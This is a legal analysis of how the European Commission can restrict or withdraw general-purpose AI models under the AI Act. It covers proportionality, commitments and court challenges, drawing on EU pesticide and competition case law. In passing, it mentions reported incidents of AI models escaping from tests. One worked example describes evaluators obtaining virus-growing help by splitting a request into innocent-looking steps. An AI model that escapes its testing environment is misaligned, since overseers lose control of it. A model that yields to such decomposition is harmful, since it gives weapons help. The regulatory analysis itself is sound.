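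According to Recital 33 of the July amendment, published on EUR-Lex, the law had to "specify, complement, and frame certain essential elements" of the AI Office's powers over systems. The wording matters because the treaties reserve the essential elements of a law to the legislature. In *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10, 2012), which concerned border guards who stop and search ships, the Court of Justice held that powers to interfere significantly with people's fundamental rights need the legislature's involvement. Keeping a company's main product off the market interferes less drastically than detaining people at sea, but it affects the company's freedom to conduct a business, which the Charter also protects.

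The legislature may have left out an interim power over models because it thought Article 93(1)(c), combined with the urgency exception, was enough. This explanation is plausible. It is also a reply to CCIA Europe's broader claim that the EU granted such powers only over AI systems, since Article 93(1)(c) plainly concerns models. But if this explanation is right, the Commission did not need Article 5(3). CCIA Europe therefore has the stronger case against Article 5(3), though not against emergency restrictions in general.

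### The plea of illegality

A developer can no longer ask the court to annul the Procedural Regulation directly, because the time limit expired in October 2026. But under Article 277 TFEU, a developer that challenges a decision can still argue that the general rule behind it is unlawful, which is called a plea of illegality.

A challenge to an interim order would go as follows:

1. The Commission orders the developer to keep a model off the market and cites Article 5(3).
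2. The developer asks the General Court to annul that order, within the time limit for challenging the order.
3. As one of its arguments, the developer pleads that Article 5(3) goes beyond Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act.
4. If the court agrees, it declines to apply Article 5(3) in the case and annuls the order for lack of a legal basis.

A developer cannot bring the plea as a separate action. It can raise the plea only against a rule that the contested decision is based on or directly connected with, so a developer that had only received an information request could not use it to challenge Article 5(3). Article 5(3) does not affect any company until the Commission applies it, so the Commission could hardly object that a developer raising the plea should have sued in the summer of 2026.

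If the plea succeeded, the Procedural Regulation, including the challenged rule, would formally remain in force, and the court's ruling would bind only in that case. In practice, however, the Commission could not go on using a provision that the court had found unlawful.

The Commission might try to defend the order by arguing that Article 93(1)(c) would have justified it anyway. EU courts sometimes overlook a citation of the wrong legal basis if the mistake affected neither the content of the act nor the procedure. The Commission's argument would be difficult to make if the order did not mention Article 93, because the developer would have had no reason to address that article's conditions. A careful Commission would cite both provisions from the start and explain why the conditions of each were met.

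### Meta and TikTok's supervisory fees

In September 2025, Meta and TikTok won two cases because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay an annual fee towards the cost of their supervision, in proportion to their average monthly users in the EU. For the 2023 fees, the Commission estimated user numbers with data from two outside companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, and described its method in an annex to each fee decision.

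TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own figures and had no power to set a new method in an individual decision. It also argued that parts of the underlying delegated regulation were illegal. Such a regulation is a delegated act, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act, and the European Parliament or the Council can object before the act takes effect.

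In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (T-58/24, 2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and did not have to rely on the platforms' figures, because it had good reason to doubt that the companies all counted users in the same way. But attaching the method to each decision did not allow the Commission to avoid the scrutiny that applies to delegated acts. The court annulled the decision setting TikTok's fee and, in a parallel case (T-55/24), the one setting Meta's.

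The companies gained little money from this. According to the court's press release, the judges found no error in the obligation to pay, so they maintained the decisions' effects for up to 12 months after the judgments become final. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by PYMNTS, called the change "a purely formal correction on the procedure".

The Commission nevertheless appealed. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment* dates the appeal in Meta's case (C-744/25 P) to 20 November 2025, and MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reported in January that the Commission had appealed in both cases. No ruling by the Court of Justice was known in early December 2026, so the judgments are not final and the Court could still reject their reasoning.

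If the fee judgments stand, they will help a developer that challenges Article 5(3), because the General Court annulled the decisions for bypassing the proper procedure even though their content was largely acceptable. The cases differ, however, because the Digital Services Act empowered the Commission to set the fee method by delegated act, while the AI Act does not empower it to create new enforcement powers over models by any kind of act. If Article 93 does not already cover interim measures, only the legislature can add them, and the Commission could not repair the fault by adopting the same rule in a different form. The fee judgments also concerned the content of individual decisions, so they are not an example of a successful plea of illegality against a general rule.

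### Example: a model blocked on the eve of release

A developer that has signed the Code of Practice plans to release a new model in the EU on Thursday 4 March 2027. On Tuesday, an outside researcher with early access shows the AI Office that the model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. The developer's safety framework requires a filter at that level of ability, but the researcher found none. On Wednesday, without hearing the developer, the Commission orders it under Article 5(3) not to release the model. The order has no end date.

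The Commission could not have held an ordinary hearing in time. Even if it had written to the developer on Tuesday, the minimum period would have run until 16 March, 12 days after the planned release. The Code's timetable can cause this problem because the AI Office may receive a signatory's framework only a week before the model comes out.

The urgency depends on how the developer releases the model. If it plans to publish the weights for anyone to download, nobody can retrieve the copies afterwards, so the Commission has a strong case for acting at once. CCIA Europe says that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models. That is a good objection to a ban after publication, and a reason for the Commission to act quickly before then. If customers will reach the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can switch it off at any time. In that case,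 the Commission could have telephoned on Tuesday, asked for a delay of a few days and heard the developer's explanation.

The developer could also argue that the emergency was the Commission's fault. That argument would be convincing if the AI Office had received the same test results in January and done nothing, but not if it first saw them on Tuesday.

The prima facie finding is a further weakness, because the model is not yet on the market and the developer can invoke the exemption for research and testing. The Commission can rely on Article 55(1)(b) in response if the developer already sells another model with systemic risk in the EU. Otherwise, it is difficult to say which duty the developer has already broken. Article 93(1)(c) would suit this situation better because it does not expressly require an infringement. The developer would reply that point (c) mentions only restricting, withdrawing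 and recalling a model, whereas Article 79 refers to measures to "prohibit or restrict" an AI system. A court might not accept that argument, since it would be odd if the Commission had to let a dangerous model onto the market before it could remove it.

Suppose the Commission invites comments on 5 March, and the developer replies on 10 March that the researcher tested an old version and that the developer installed the filter on 1 March. The Commission must then review the order promptly. It could have the AI Office repeat the researcher's test on the current version, which might take a few days, and lift the order if the filter works. If it left the reply unread until May, it would breach Article 18(3) even if the original order had been justified. It is uncertain whether a court would then annul the order from the beginning or only from when the review became overdue.

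The developer should answer the Commission and prepare its court case at the same time. Its main arguments would be the plea of illegality against Article 5(3), the lack of an infringement and the missing end date. A judgment would probably come long after the model was out of date, so the developer would also ask the court to suspend the restriction while the case was pending.

The Commission could have avoided much of this risk with a different order. It could have requested a restriction under Article 93(1)(c), explained why even a two-day hearing was impossible, limited the restriction to three weeks and offered a hearing that Friday. The plea of illegality would then have been irrelevant, and the developer would have risked a fine by releasing the model anyway.

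## How severe may a demanded change or restriction be?

Under the principle of proportionality, which binds every EU institution, the Commission may not demand more of a developer than the danger justifies. If a filter would remove a risk as well as a ban would, the Commission must choose the filter. But the principle gives companies limited protection. In the closest precedents, on hormones and pesticides, judges accepted bans that cost producers a great deal, and the Commission lost only where it had not compared the consequences of acting and not acting. A developer that proposes its own remedy gives up much of this protection.

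### The three parts of the test

The standard statement of the principle comes from the Court of Justice's *The Queen v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte Fedesa* (1990). The EU had banned the use of five hormones in livestock farming, and an industry federation and several manufacturers challenged the ban. The test has three parts, and the challengers had an argument on each:

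1. Suitability: the measure must be able to achieve its aim. The challengers said that inspectors could not enforce the ban, because all meat contains natural hormones, and that a black market would follow. The Court replied that other methods of control existed.
2. Necessity: if several measures would work, the authority must choose the least onerous. The challengers proposed consumer information. The Court accepted the legislature's view that neither information nor labelling would achieve the ban's aims.
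3. Balance: the disadvantages must not be disproportionate to the aim. The challengers pointed to heavy losses. The Court considered the aims important enough to justify "even substantial negative financial consequences for certain traders".

The challengers lost on every point, partly because the Court asked only whether the ban was "manifestly inappropriate". It chose this lenient standard because the legislature had made a political choice about farm policy. A developer could argue for closer review of a request under Article 93 of the AI Act, because the request concerns a single company and the Commission makes it under rules set by the legislature. The Commission would reply that the General Court applied the lenient standard to the Commission's own pesticide restrictions in 2018. That case also concerned agriculture, and no court has decided which standard applies to AI models.

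The condition "where necessary and appropriate" in Article 93(1) corresponds to the first two parts of the proportionality test. The third part applies anyway, because proportionality is a general principle of EU law. Under the broad reading of point (c), the Commission can restrict or recall a model without meeting any other condition, so proportionality is the main limit on the most severe measures in the Act.

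The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice also states that the effort a signatory puts into assessing and reducing a risk should be proportionate to that risk. This concerns the developer's duties rather than the Commission's powers, but a signatory could still cite it if the Commission demanded the same tests and paperwork for a minor update as for a new flagship model.

### Acting before the science is certain

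Tests can show that a model gives dangerous help, but not how many people will use that help to cause harm. The precautionary principle allows EU authorities to act despite such uncertainty. In a 2021 judgment on Bayer's pesticides (C-499/18 P), the Court of Justice held that authorities may restrict a product before it is fully clear whether a risk is real and how serious it is. They do not have to complete an exhaustive assessment first or wait for studies still under way.

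The General Court's *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the judgment under appeal in that case, sets out three steps. The authority identifies a possible harm, assesses the risk, and chooses measures if the risk is greater than society should accept. Scientific experts must carry out the scientific part of the assessment. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is political, and the authority may consider how severe the harm would be and whether it could be reversed.

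Article 55(1)(b) sets no limit on the remaining risk. By analogy with the pesticide cases, the Commission might be able to accept a developer's test results and still decide that the remaining risk was too high.

The principle does not allow an authority to act on conjecture or insist on zero risk. The authority must use the best scientific data available, and its measures must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with its measures in similar cases. A prediction that some future model might help terrorists would therefore not justify restricting today's model, but a careful test in which today's model gave usable help could, even if nobody had yet misused it.

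The General Court describes the precautionary principle as protecting public health, safety and the environment. Biological weapons and attacks on hospitals clearly threaten health and safety. It is less certain that the Commission could rely on the principle against a model that manipulates voters, although the AI Act also protects democracy.

### Two pesticide cases with different results

In 2013 the Commission restricted four insecticides to protect bees. Three were neonicotinoids made by Bayer and Syngenta, and the fourth was BASF's fipronil. The General Court (2018) upheld the restrictions on the neonicotinoids but annulled most of those on fipronil in *BASF Agro* (T-584/13).

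The Commission lost the BASF case because it had not compared how acting and doing nothing would affect the interests at stake. The court held that this omission breached the precautionary principle itself. The Commission's freedom to act under uncertainty therefore comes with a duty to make this comparison.

The Commission had made a comparison for the neonicotinoids, though a thin one. An annex to an internal note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible commissioner summarised the main results of an industry study on the economic effects of a ban. According to the note, the European Parliament would soon discuss a total ban, and the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products. Bayer and Syngenta claimed that the Commission had carried out no impact assessment. The General Court disagreed, because no rule required the assessment to take a particular form or include a precise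 calculation. The Commission only had to know the likely effects and take them into account.

Bayer and Syngenta also argued that milder measures would have been enough. The court accepted the Commission's reasons for rejecting each of them:

- Monitoring programmes collect data about a risk but do not prevent it.
- Nobody can easily check whether users follow labels and instructions. In an EU-wide survey, 34% of respondents read the instructions on pesticide labels only "sometimes" or "never".
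- Deflectors on sowing machines reduce the dust that reaches bees, but not the insecticide in pollen and nectar, and significant exposure to dust could remain.

Bayer appealed, arguing among other things that the General Court had wrongly accepted a four-bullet summary of an industry paper as a sufficient impact assessment. The Court of Justice dismissed the appeal. It held that once the Commission has solid and convincing evidence that raises reasonable doubt about a substance, the producer must show that the substance meets the approval criteria. The Court also left open whether the pesticide regulation requires a separate comparison of costs and benefits, because the Commission had made one anyway. *BASF Agro* is therefore a somewhat weaker precedent than it first appears.

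### How far the pesticide cases apply to AI models

The reasoning in *BASF Agro* probably applies to AI models. The General Court took the duty to compare action with inaction from the Commission's own 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, which is not limited to pesticides. If the Commission invoked precaution to restrict a model, it would need some record that it had considered the effects on the developer, customers and the public. A few pages of genuine analysis might be enough, so this argument will help a developer only if the Commission neglected that analysis.

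The rule on the burden of proof is harder to transfer. A pesticide needs approval before anyone may sell it, and the producer must prove that the product meets the criteria. A developer can release a model without approval, so the Commission would normally have to prove its case throughout. Under Article 93(1)(b), the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern", which is close to the solid evidence and reasonable doubt required in *Bayer*. A developer outside the Code is in a weaker position because Article 55(2) requires it to demonstrate other adequate means of compliance.

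Member states could also authorise a restricted pesticide for up to 120 days where farmers had no alternative, and the General Court relied on this exception when it found the ban's economic effects acceptable. The AI Act has no such exception for a hospital or a software company that depends on a withdrawn model. The Commission would have to include a transition period or exemptions in the measure itself, and a measure without them would be easier to challenge in court.

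A developer may also have a stronger case than Bayer had for asking the Commission to wait. The missing data on bees would have taken at least one or two years to produce, and the courts agreed that the Commission did not have to wait. A developer can often repeat a model test within days. If it offers to do so and the danger is not immediate, the Commission will find it harder to justify refusing to wait.

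In *Bayer*, the Commission had banned the spraying of leaves although EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, had assessed only treated seeds and granules. The court allowed this to the extent that the Commission could reasonably assume similar risks. It accepted that spray could reach the soil and enter plants through their roots, but rejected a second explanation that relied on a single study of a different neonicotinoid. The ruling is relevant to AI because developers sell families of related models. If the AI Office tested one version of a model, the Commission could probably extend a measure to a close variant with the same abilities and safeguards, though having the same developer would not be reason enough.

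### Example: no threshold for biological misuse

A developer names biological weapons as a danger in its safety framework but sets no threshold at which it would add safeguards. The AI Office evaluates the model under Article 92. The model refuses direct questions about a dangerous virus, but it gives practical help with growing the virus when evaluators break the request into small, innocent-looking steps. The Commission concludes that this raises serious and substantiated concern.

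The developer runs the model only on its own servers. Thousands of companies have built products on it, including some in drug research, and a stronger successor is due in six weeks. The Commission could consider five measures:

| Measure | Effect on the danger | Cost to the developer | Effect on firms that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten framework with a threshold | None at first, but better decisions about later models | Staff time, and less freedom over later releases | None at first |
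| Added safeguards, such as a filter that examines whole conversations | Large, if the filter passes a repeat test | Engineering work, slower answers and some wrongly refused requests | Small for most, though biology firms meet more refusals |
| Limited access, with advanced biology only for vetted customers | Large, if the vetting works | Cost of vetting and some lost sales | Small for most, with delays for research firms |
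| Delayed release of the successor | None for the current model, but no stronger one joins it | High if rivals release first | Postponed upgrades |
| Withdrawal of the current model | Complete for this model, but small overall if rival models give the same help | Very high | Severe, since firms must change supplier or rebuild products |

Rewriting the framework is the least burdensome measure, but it would not immediately change the model's answers, so it is unsuitable as the only response to the present danger. The Commission might also want it, although it is doubtful whether a change to a policy document counts as a "mitigation measure" under Article 93(1)(b).

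Added safeguards are the natural first choice, and the developer should propose specific ones and offer a repeat test. The *Bayer* case suggests which proposals would fail. A ban on weapons research in the terms of service is like a pesticide label, because the people who matter most will ignore it. A filter that covers the chatbot but not the programming interface is like a deflector that stops the dust but not the contaminated pollen. Monitoring is more useful for AI than it was for bees if the developer can detect a suspicious customer and block the account before the model gives dangerous help.

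Limited access would slow drug researchers somewhat but leave most customers unaffected. The Commission could combine it with the new filter and lift the limit once the filter had passed a repeat test. The Code lists limiting a model to vetted users and widening access in stages as examples of safeguards, so a signatory could hardly call this measure unreasonable in principle.

Only evidence about the successor would justify a delay. The Commission could reasonably assume that a stronger model trained in a similar way would give at least as much dangerous help. That assumption would be weaker if the developer had already built the new filter into the successor. A request to hold the release until the successor passes the same test would be less onerous than a fixed six-month delay and more closely connected to the danger. It is uncertain whether Article 93 covers a model not yet on the market.

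Withdrawal would be hard to defend while an effective filter was available. The case for withdrawal would be strong if the filter failed repeated tests or the developer refused to install one. The Commission would also have to explain what it meant by "withdrawal", because the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for models, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy. Withdrawal prevents further supply, while recall includes disabling a system that customers already have. By analogy, the Commission could stop new sales of the model but let existing customers keep using it for a few months, which would be much less disruptive.

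The developer might object that a rival's model gives the same help and is still on sale. That would weaken the case for withdrawal, since a criminal could switch models. To claim unequal treatment, the developer would need good evidence. Syngenta made a similar claim about another insecticide, but the General Court rejected it because that product had gone through a different procedure under older criteria, and one example did not prove a practice. The developer's best evidence would be that the AI Office knew of comparable results for the rival's model and had done nothing.

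On these facts, a court would probably uphold a request for a better filter, with advanced biology limited to vetted users until the filter passes a test, but would probably not uphold a request for immediate withdrawal. Both conclusions are inferences from cases about other products.

### Models that anyone can download

The comparison changes if the developer has published the model's weights. People who have downloaded them can run the model on their own computers and remove its refusals with further training. A filter on the developer's servers does not affect those copies, and the developer cannot recall, disable or delete them.

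A recall would be unsuitable if its aim was to eliminate every copy. The Commission could still ask the developer to take down its download page and stop supplying new versions, which would make the model somewhat harder to obtain. The Commission would have to be realistic about how much this could achieve, because the benefit shrinks as more copies spread, while researchers and small companies lose an official and secure source.

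In the pesticide case, the Commission could also ban the sale of seeds that companies had lawfully treated before the restrictions. The General Court accepted this as the only way to stop old stocks from circulating. Article 93 does not give the Commission an equivalent power over copied weights, because it allows requests to providers but not to a website or company that merely hosts or runs the files.

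The case for strict measures is therefore stronger before a model's weights are published. Since authorities may take the irreversibility of harm into account, a delay that would be excessive for a model on the developer's own servers may be proportionate for one that anyone can download. A less onerous option is to let the developer sell access through its servers and publish the weights only after further tests. The developer could also remove dangerous biological material from the training data, but that might require retraining the model at great expense.

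### Binding commitments

A developer can avoid a request for measures by offering its own remedy, which the Commission may decline or, under Article 93(3), make binding. The developer must make this offer during a structured dialogue with the AI Office, and the remedy must consist of measures to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level.

The European Commission's edition of Article 93(3) does not require a prior evaluation. On the narrow reading of Article 93(1), the Commission cannot order better safeguards without such an evaluation, but it can accept a provider's commitment to adopt them. EU competition law also allows the Commission to obtain by agreement something it has no power to demand, and the leading judgment there makes such agreements hard to challenge.

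The Court of Justice's *European Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010) concerned the two largest suppliers of rough diamonds. De Beers, the market leader, had agreed to buy diamonds from its Russian rival Alrosa, and the Commission feared that this harmed competition. The companies first offered jointly to reduce the sales. After other firms criticised that offer, De Beers alone offered to end its purchases. According to *Kroes breekt diamantmonopolie De Beers open*, De Beers would buy $600 million worth in 2006, $500 million in 2007, $400 million in 2008 and nothing from 2009. The Commission made this commitment binding, and Alrosa, which had lost its biggest customer without agreeing to the new terms, went to court.

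The General Court sided with Alrosa in 2007. It applied a nearly full proportionality test because a Commission decision makes a commitment binding on the company, and it concluded that ending the purchases completely went too far. In 2010, the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and found neither a manifest error nor a breach of proportionality. *Best and even better practices in commitment procedures after Alrosa* explains that the Court of Justice largely dispensed with the proportionality review because companies offer commitments voluntarily.

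When a company offers commitments, the Commission must still check that they address its concerns and that the company has not offered milder ones that would do so equally well. The Commission must also consider the interests of third parties. It does not have to look for milder solutions itself, and a company that offers commitments accepts that they may go beyond what the Commission could have imposed.

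The same reasoning would probably apply to Article 93(3), since the two procedures are similar. A developer should therefore start by offering the narrowest commitments that would address the risk, in writing and with supporting test results. If it first offers to withdraw the model, it will find it hard to argue later that a filter would have been enough.

The AI Act leaves gaps in its rules on commitments that competition law has filled. Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to fine a company for breaking a commitment and to reopen the case if the company breaks it or the facts change. Article 101 of the AI Act allows a fine for ignoring a "requested" measure, which does not obviously include a measure the developer offered. It mentions commitments under Article 93(3) only as a factor the Commission must consider when setting a fine. Article 93(3) does not specify how long a commitment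 lasts or when the Commission may reopen the case. The Commission and the developer would both benefit from settling these points in the decision, particularly because a safeguard designed for one model may make no sense for its successor.

### Will disputes end in negotiation?

The law gives both sides good reasons to negotiate. Bayer's dispute lasted eight years, from the restrictions of 2013 to the final judgment in 2021, and Alrosa's lasted more than four, while a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. A developer that makes a commitment avoids a formal request and the fine for ignoring it, and keeps some control over the technical solution. The AI Office saves scarce staff time, and the Commission avoids a court test of its disputed powers.

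Experience with other EU laws supports this. In the first years after commitment decisions became available in 2004, they made up about half of the Commission's competition decisions outside hard-core cartel cases. Cavicchi, in a paper on such decisions, expected the trend to continue after *Alrosa* and thought restraint would depend more on the Commission than on the courts. On 5 August 2024, 105 days after opening a case under the Digital Services Act, the Commission accepted TikTok's commitment to permanently withdraw its Lite rewards programme.

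Cengiz (2011) argues that the lenient review in *Alrosa* gives too little protection against misuse of power by the Commission. This objection is especially strong when a developer's main product is at risk, because the developer may agree to almost anything to avoid a withdrawal. But the developer can still refuse and insist on the full proportionality test, which is more useful if the Commission's legal basis is weak. A developer with good test results and a disputed reading of Article 93 that favours it has less reason to settle than one that ignored its own alarming results.

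The firms that build on a model are in a weaker position, much like Alrosa's. A developer might agree to switch off a function that its customers depend on, especially if that function earns it little. Gerard (2010), in *Alrosa, negotiated procedures and the procedural economy/due process conundrum*, praised the General Court for trying to fill a "legal black hole" in such parties' procedural rights, and noted that the Court of Justice then dismissed Alrosa's action in four paragraphs. In competition cases the Commission must at least publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments before making them binding. Article 93(3) contains no such duty, so customers might not learn of an agreement until the function is switched off.

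## Which Commission steps can be challenged in court, by whom and by when?

A developer has two months and 10 days to ask the General Court to annul any Commission act that changes its legal position. Such acts include interim measures, binding commitments and fines, but not informal talks or preliminary findings. Requests for measures under Article 93 of the AI Act are harder to classify, because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one even though the Act calls it a "request". The developer can probably challenge the request itself. A developer that waits for the fine may be too late to dispute the request.

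### The action for annulment

Article 263 TFEU provides four grounds for annulment:

- Lack of competence: the Commission had no power to act. A developer would use this ground to argue that the Act does not allow interim measures against models.
- Infringement of an essential procedural requirement: for example, the Commission held no hearing or gave no proper reasons, or the AI Office did not consult the AI Board before an evaluation.
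- Infringement of the treaties or of any rule of law relating to their application: this is the widest ground. It covers misreadings of the Act, factual errors, disproportionate measures and breaches of the Charter.
- Misuse of powers: the Commission used a power for a purpose other than the one for which it exists, such as restricting an American model to help a European rival. This ground rarely succeeds, because the developer needs objective evidence of the hidden purpose.

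The two months run from the day the Commission notifies the developer. The court's rules add 10 days "on account of distance", wherever the developer is based. A developer notified of a decision on 3 February 2027 would have until 13 April to bring its case. The judges check the deadline even if the Commission does not raise it, and excuse lateness only in exceptional circumstances. A foreign developer also needs a lawyer entitled to practise before a court in the European Economic Area.

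### Why preparatory steps are excluded

The leading judgment is *Judgment of the Court, IBM/Commission, Case 60/81* (1981). In December 1980 the Commission sent IBM a statement of objections, competition law's equivalent of preliminary findings. The Commission accused IBM of abusing its dominance in computers, for instance by including memory and basic software in the price of its processors. IBM asked the Court of Justice to annul the statement and the opening of the procedure.

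IBM argued that the statement fixed the Commission's position and was a precondition for any fine. It also said it now had to choose between changing its business and running a greater risk of being fined. The Commission replied that no investigation could work if companies could go to court at every stage. It added that companies would suffer too, because they would have to challenge each unfavourable step or be bound by it.

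The Court dismissed IBM's action as inadmissible. It held that a company can challenge a measure only if it has binding legal effects and clearly alters the company's legal position. This depends on the measure's substance, not its form. The statement of objections did not oblige IBM to change anything, and the increased risk of a fine was "merely a consequence of fact". A company can still complain about faults in a preparatory step when it challenges the final decision.

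The General Court, known until 2009 as the Court of First Instance, has applied this rule widely, including to the opening of an anti-dumping investigation (*Case T-134/95* (1996)) and to documents that officials draw up during an investigation (*Case T-9/97* (1997)). In Case T-10/92 and three joined cases (1992), cement companies could not separately challenge the Commission's refusal to show them its whole file, though they could raise the point when challenging the final decision.

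Applied to the AI Act, the rule gives these results:

| Step | Can the developer seek annulment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Informal or structured dialogue | No | It imposes no duty |
| "Simple request for information" | Probably not | The Commission reportedly does not fine a company for leaving the first letter unanswered |
| Decision demanding model access | Almost certainly | The Procedural Regulation calls it a decision, and refusal can lead to a fine |
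| Preliminary findings | No | They are preparatory, like the statement in *IBM* |
| Request for measures | Probably | Ignoring it can lead to a fine, but no court has ruled on the point |
| Decision accepting commitments | Yes, though the developer will struggle to win | It is binding, but the developer proposed its terms |
| Interim measures | Yes | They bind the developer at once |
| Fine | Yes | It is a final decision |

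It is uncertain which information requests a developer can challenge in court. EU competition law distinguishes simple requests, which a company may leave unanswered, from binding decisions, which it can challenge. Article 91 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and under its fifth paragraph the developer "shall supply" the information. A developer could therefore argue that even the first request is binding and so open to challenge. The Commission's practice of sending a second request before any fine weakens that argument, but makes it likely that a developer could challenge the second request.

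Some intermediate decisions cause harm that a later judgment could not undo. In *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Court of Justice let a company challenge the Commission's decision to disclose its business secrets to a complainant. Under Article 9 of the European Commission's Procedural Regulation, the Commission first announces that it intends to disclose such information. If the company objects, the Commission may then adopt a reasoned decision that takes effect after at least a week. In *Automobiles Peugeot SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1997), which involved a similar competition procedure, the Court of First Instance treated a first-stage letter as preparatory. A developer would therefore have to wait for the second-stage decision before bringing a challenge, and could then have only a week to obtain an urgent court order to stop the disclosure.

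Under this rule, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could challenge the opening of formal proceedings over the summer's incidents, which Stanciuc says may happen soon. They also cannot ask the court in advance whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, the question Euronews raised in October, because Article 263 allows actions only against acts the Commission has already adopted. Their first realistic opportunity to sue would come if the Commission issued a binding demand for information or model access, which they could challenge on the ground that the Commission lacked competence.

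### The case that a "request" for measures is binding

The best argument that a request for measures can be challenged comes from Article 101. As reproduced by Osborne Clarke, it lists failure to comply with a requested measure as a ground for a fine, separate from infringement of the Act's other provisions. Suppose an evaluation raises serious concern about a model whose developer has broken no rule. The developer may lawfully sell the model without an extra filter until the Commission requests one, after which it can be fined for doing so. The request therefore creates a new duty, unlike the statement of objections in *IBM*.

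The closest precedent is the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court of 15 March 1967* (*Cimenteries*). Cement producers had notified the Commission of an agreement between them, and the notification protected them from fines while the Commission examined the agreement. A Commission official then sent them a registered letter ending that protection. According to Wolf, the Commission called the letter an opinion, but the Court held that it had the effect of a decision because it changed the companies' legal position. A letter under Article 93 changes a provider's legal position at least as clearly, whatever its title and whichever official signs it.

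The duty to tell a company what remedies it has, which applies through Article 94, supports the same conclusion, because that duty would be pointless if the company had no remedy until it was fined.

The Charter also guarantees an effective judicial remedy. In *Unibet* (2007), a case about Swedish gambling advertising, the Court of Justice held that a company should not have to risk penalties to get a court to review a rule. The case concerned national courts, but the principle applies just as well to a developer that doubts the legality of a Commission request.

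### The case against

Under Article 93(1), the Commission may "request" measures from providers of general-purpose AI models, while under Article 93(3), in the European Commission's edition, it may make commitments binding "by decision". Under Article 79, national authorities that find an AI system breaks the rules must "require" the company to correct it. The legislature therefore had stronger wording available than "request" but did not use it for the measures in Article 93(1).

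The Procedural Regulation offers some support for this reading. It uses the word "decision" for requests for access to a model and for interim measures, but not for requests under Article 93. Its second recital mentions both investigations and requests for measures as steps the Commission may take before opening proceedings for a fine.

On this view, a request is a formal warning. The developer may refuse, and the Commission must then open proceedings, send preliminary findings and hear the developer before it can impose a fine. The developer could raise all its objections then and again in court, so the threat of a fine would be only a "consequence of fact", as in *IBM*.

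The stronger argument is that a request for measures is binding. In *IBM*, the company risked a fine for its earlier conduct, and the statement of objections was one step towards the decision on that conduct. A request for measures, by contrast, completes its own procedure, and ignoring it is a separate ground for a fine. The Court has held since the 1960s that an act's form does not decide whether it is binding, so the differences in wording do not settle the question. The Commission also sees no contradiction between a request and a binding decision, as the Procedural Regulation's phrase "decision requesting access" shows.

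Whether the letter can be challenged also depends on its content. If it cites Article 93, specifies a measure, sets a deadline and mentions fines, a court would probably accept a challenge. If it only announces that the Commission is considering a request and invites comments, it is preparatory. A developer that receives something in between should ask the Commission in writing whether it could be fined for not complying. A "yes" would be good evidence that the letter is binding, while a "no" would make it hard for the Commission to defend a later fine.

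### What a developer risks by waiting for the fine

Under settled case law, a decision becomes final for its addressee once the time for challenging it has expired. The addressee cannot normally dispute its legality later, even in a case about another decision that relies on it. Nor can the addressee use a plea of illegality to do so, because that plea is available against general rules, not against an individual decision that the addressee could have challenged itself.

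Suppose the Commission notifies a developer on 3 February 2027 of a request to install a filter. The developer thinks the evaluation was flawed, does nothing, and is fined in 2028. If the request was binding, the deadline for challenging it was 13 April 2027. The developer could still argue that it had complied, that it had not acted intentionally or negligently, or that the fine was too high. It could probably no longer use its main defence, that the evaluation was flawed, or argue that Article 93 did not allow the request. With an annual turnover of €20 billion, it could be fined up to €600 million.

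It is safer for the developer to sue in time, because it cannot know in February whether the court will consider the request binding. It would lose nothing by waiting only if the request was not binding. If the court dismisses the action as inadmissible on that ground, the developer pays the legal costs but can still raise its arguments against any later fine. Suing does not in itself suspend the request, so the developer must still comply while the case is pending or risk a fine.

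Negotiations do not suspend the time limit either. A developer might spend March discussing the filter with the AI Office, then receive a letter in May that repeats the request. The courts treat a letter that merely confirms an earlier decision as having no new legal effects, so the May letter would not start a new time limit. It would do so if the Commission had examined significant new evidence, such as a repeat test, before sending it.

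A developer can also comply with a Commission demand and still challenge it in court. Complying avoids a fine for disobedience, and the developer may still have a legal interest in a ruling if the Commission could make the same demand of its next model.

### Customers, rivals and governments

A company that did not receive the decision can challenge it only if the decision is of "direct and individual concern" to it. Direct concern means the decision itself changes the company's legal position, not just its profits. Individual concern is harder to show. In *Plaumann* (1963), a case brought by a German clementine importer, the Court of Justice held that a decision must affect the applicant because of characteristics or circumstances that set the applicant apart from everyone else. Importing clementines was not enough, because anyone could take up that trade.

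Most firms that build on a restricted model would fail for the same reason, since any firm can become a customer. A firm might succeed if the Commission's decision named it or ended a contract for a version made specially for it. Alrosa could challenge the decision on De Beers's commitments because it named Alrosa and ended the two companies' trading relationship. Under Article 263, a firm challenging a "regulatory act" that requires no implementing measures need only show direct concern. But regulatory acts are acts of general application, so a request addressed to one developer probably does not qualify.

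Customers can also apply to intervene in the developer's own case, as the complainant Memorex did on the Commission's side in *IBM*, or sue the developer in a national court for breach of contract. If the developer cited the Commission's request as its defence, the national court could ask the Court of Justice whether the request was valid. A customer that had no clear right to challenge the request directly could still dispute its validity in the national court.

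Rivals are more likely to complain that the Commission was too lenient. In competition cases such as *Metro* (1977), the Court of Justice has allowed complainants to challenge decisions that rejected their complaints. Article 6 of the Procedural Regulation helps downstream providers (companies that build their own AI systems on another company's model) argue that they can do the same. If the Commission opened proceedings after a downstream provider complained, it must let that provider comment before it closes them. A rival that is not a downstream provider has no such right and would find it harder to sue.

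Member states do not have to show any particular interest to bring a challenge. France could challenge a restriction on a model from the French company Mistral AI even if Mistral preferred to settle. However, the campaign groups that called for stronger enforcement in 2026 would almost certainly be unable to challenge a lenient decision, because a general concern for public safety does not distinguish them individually.

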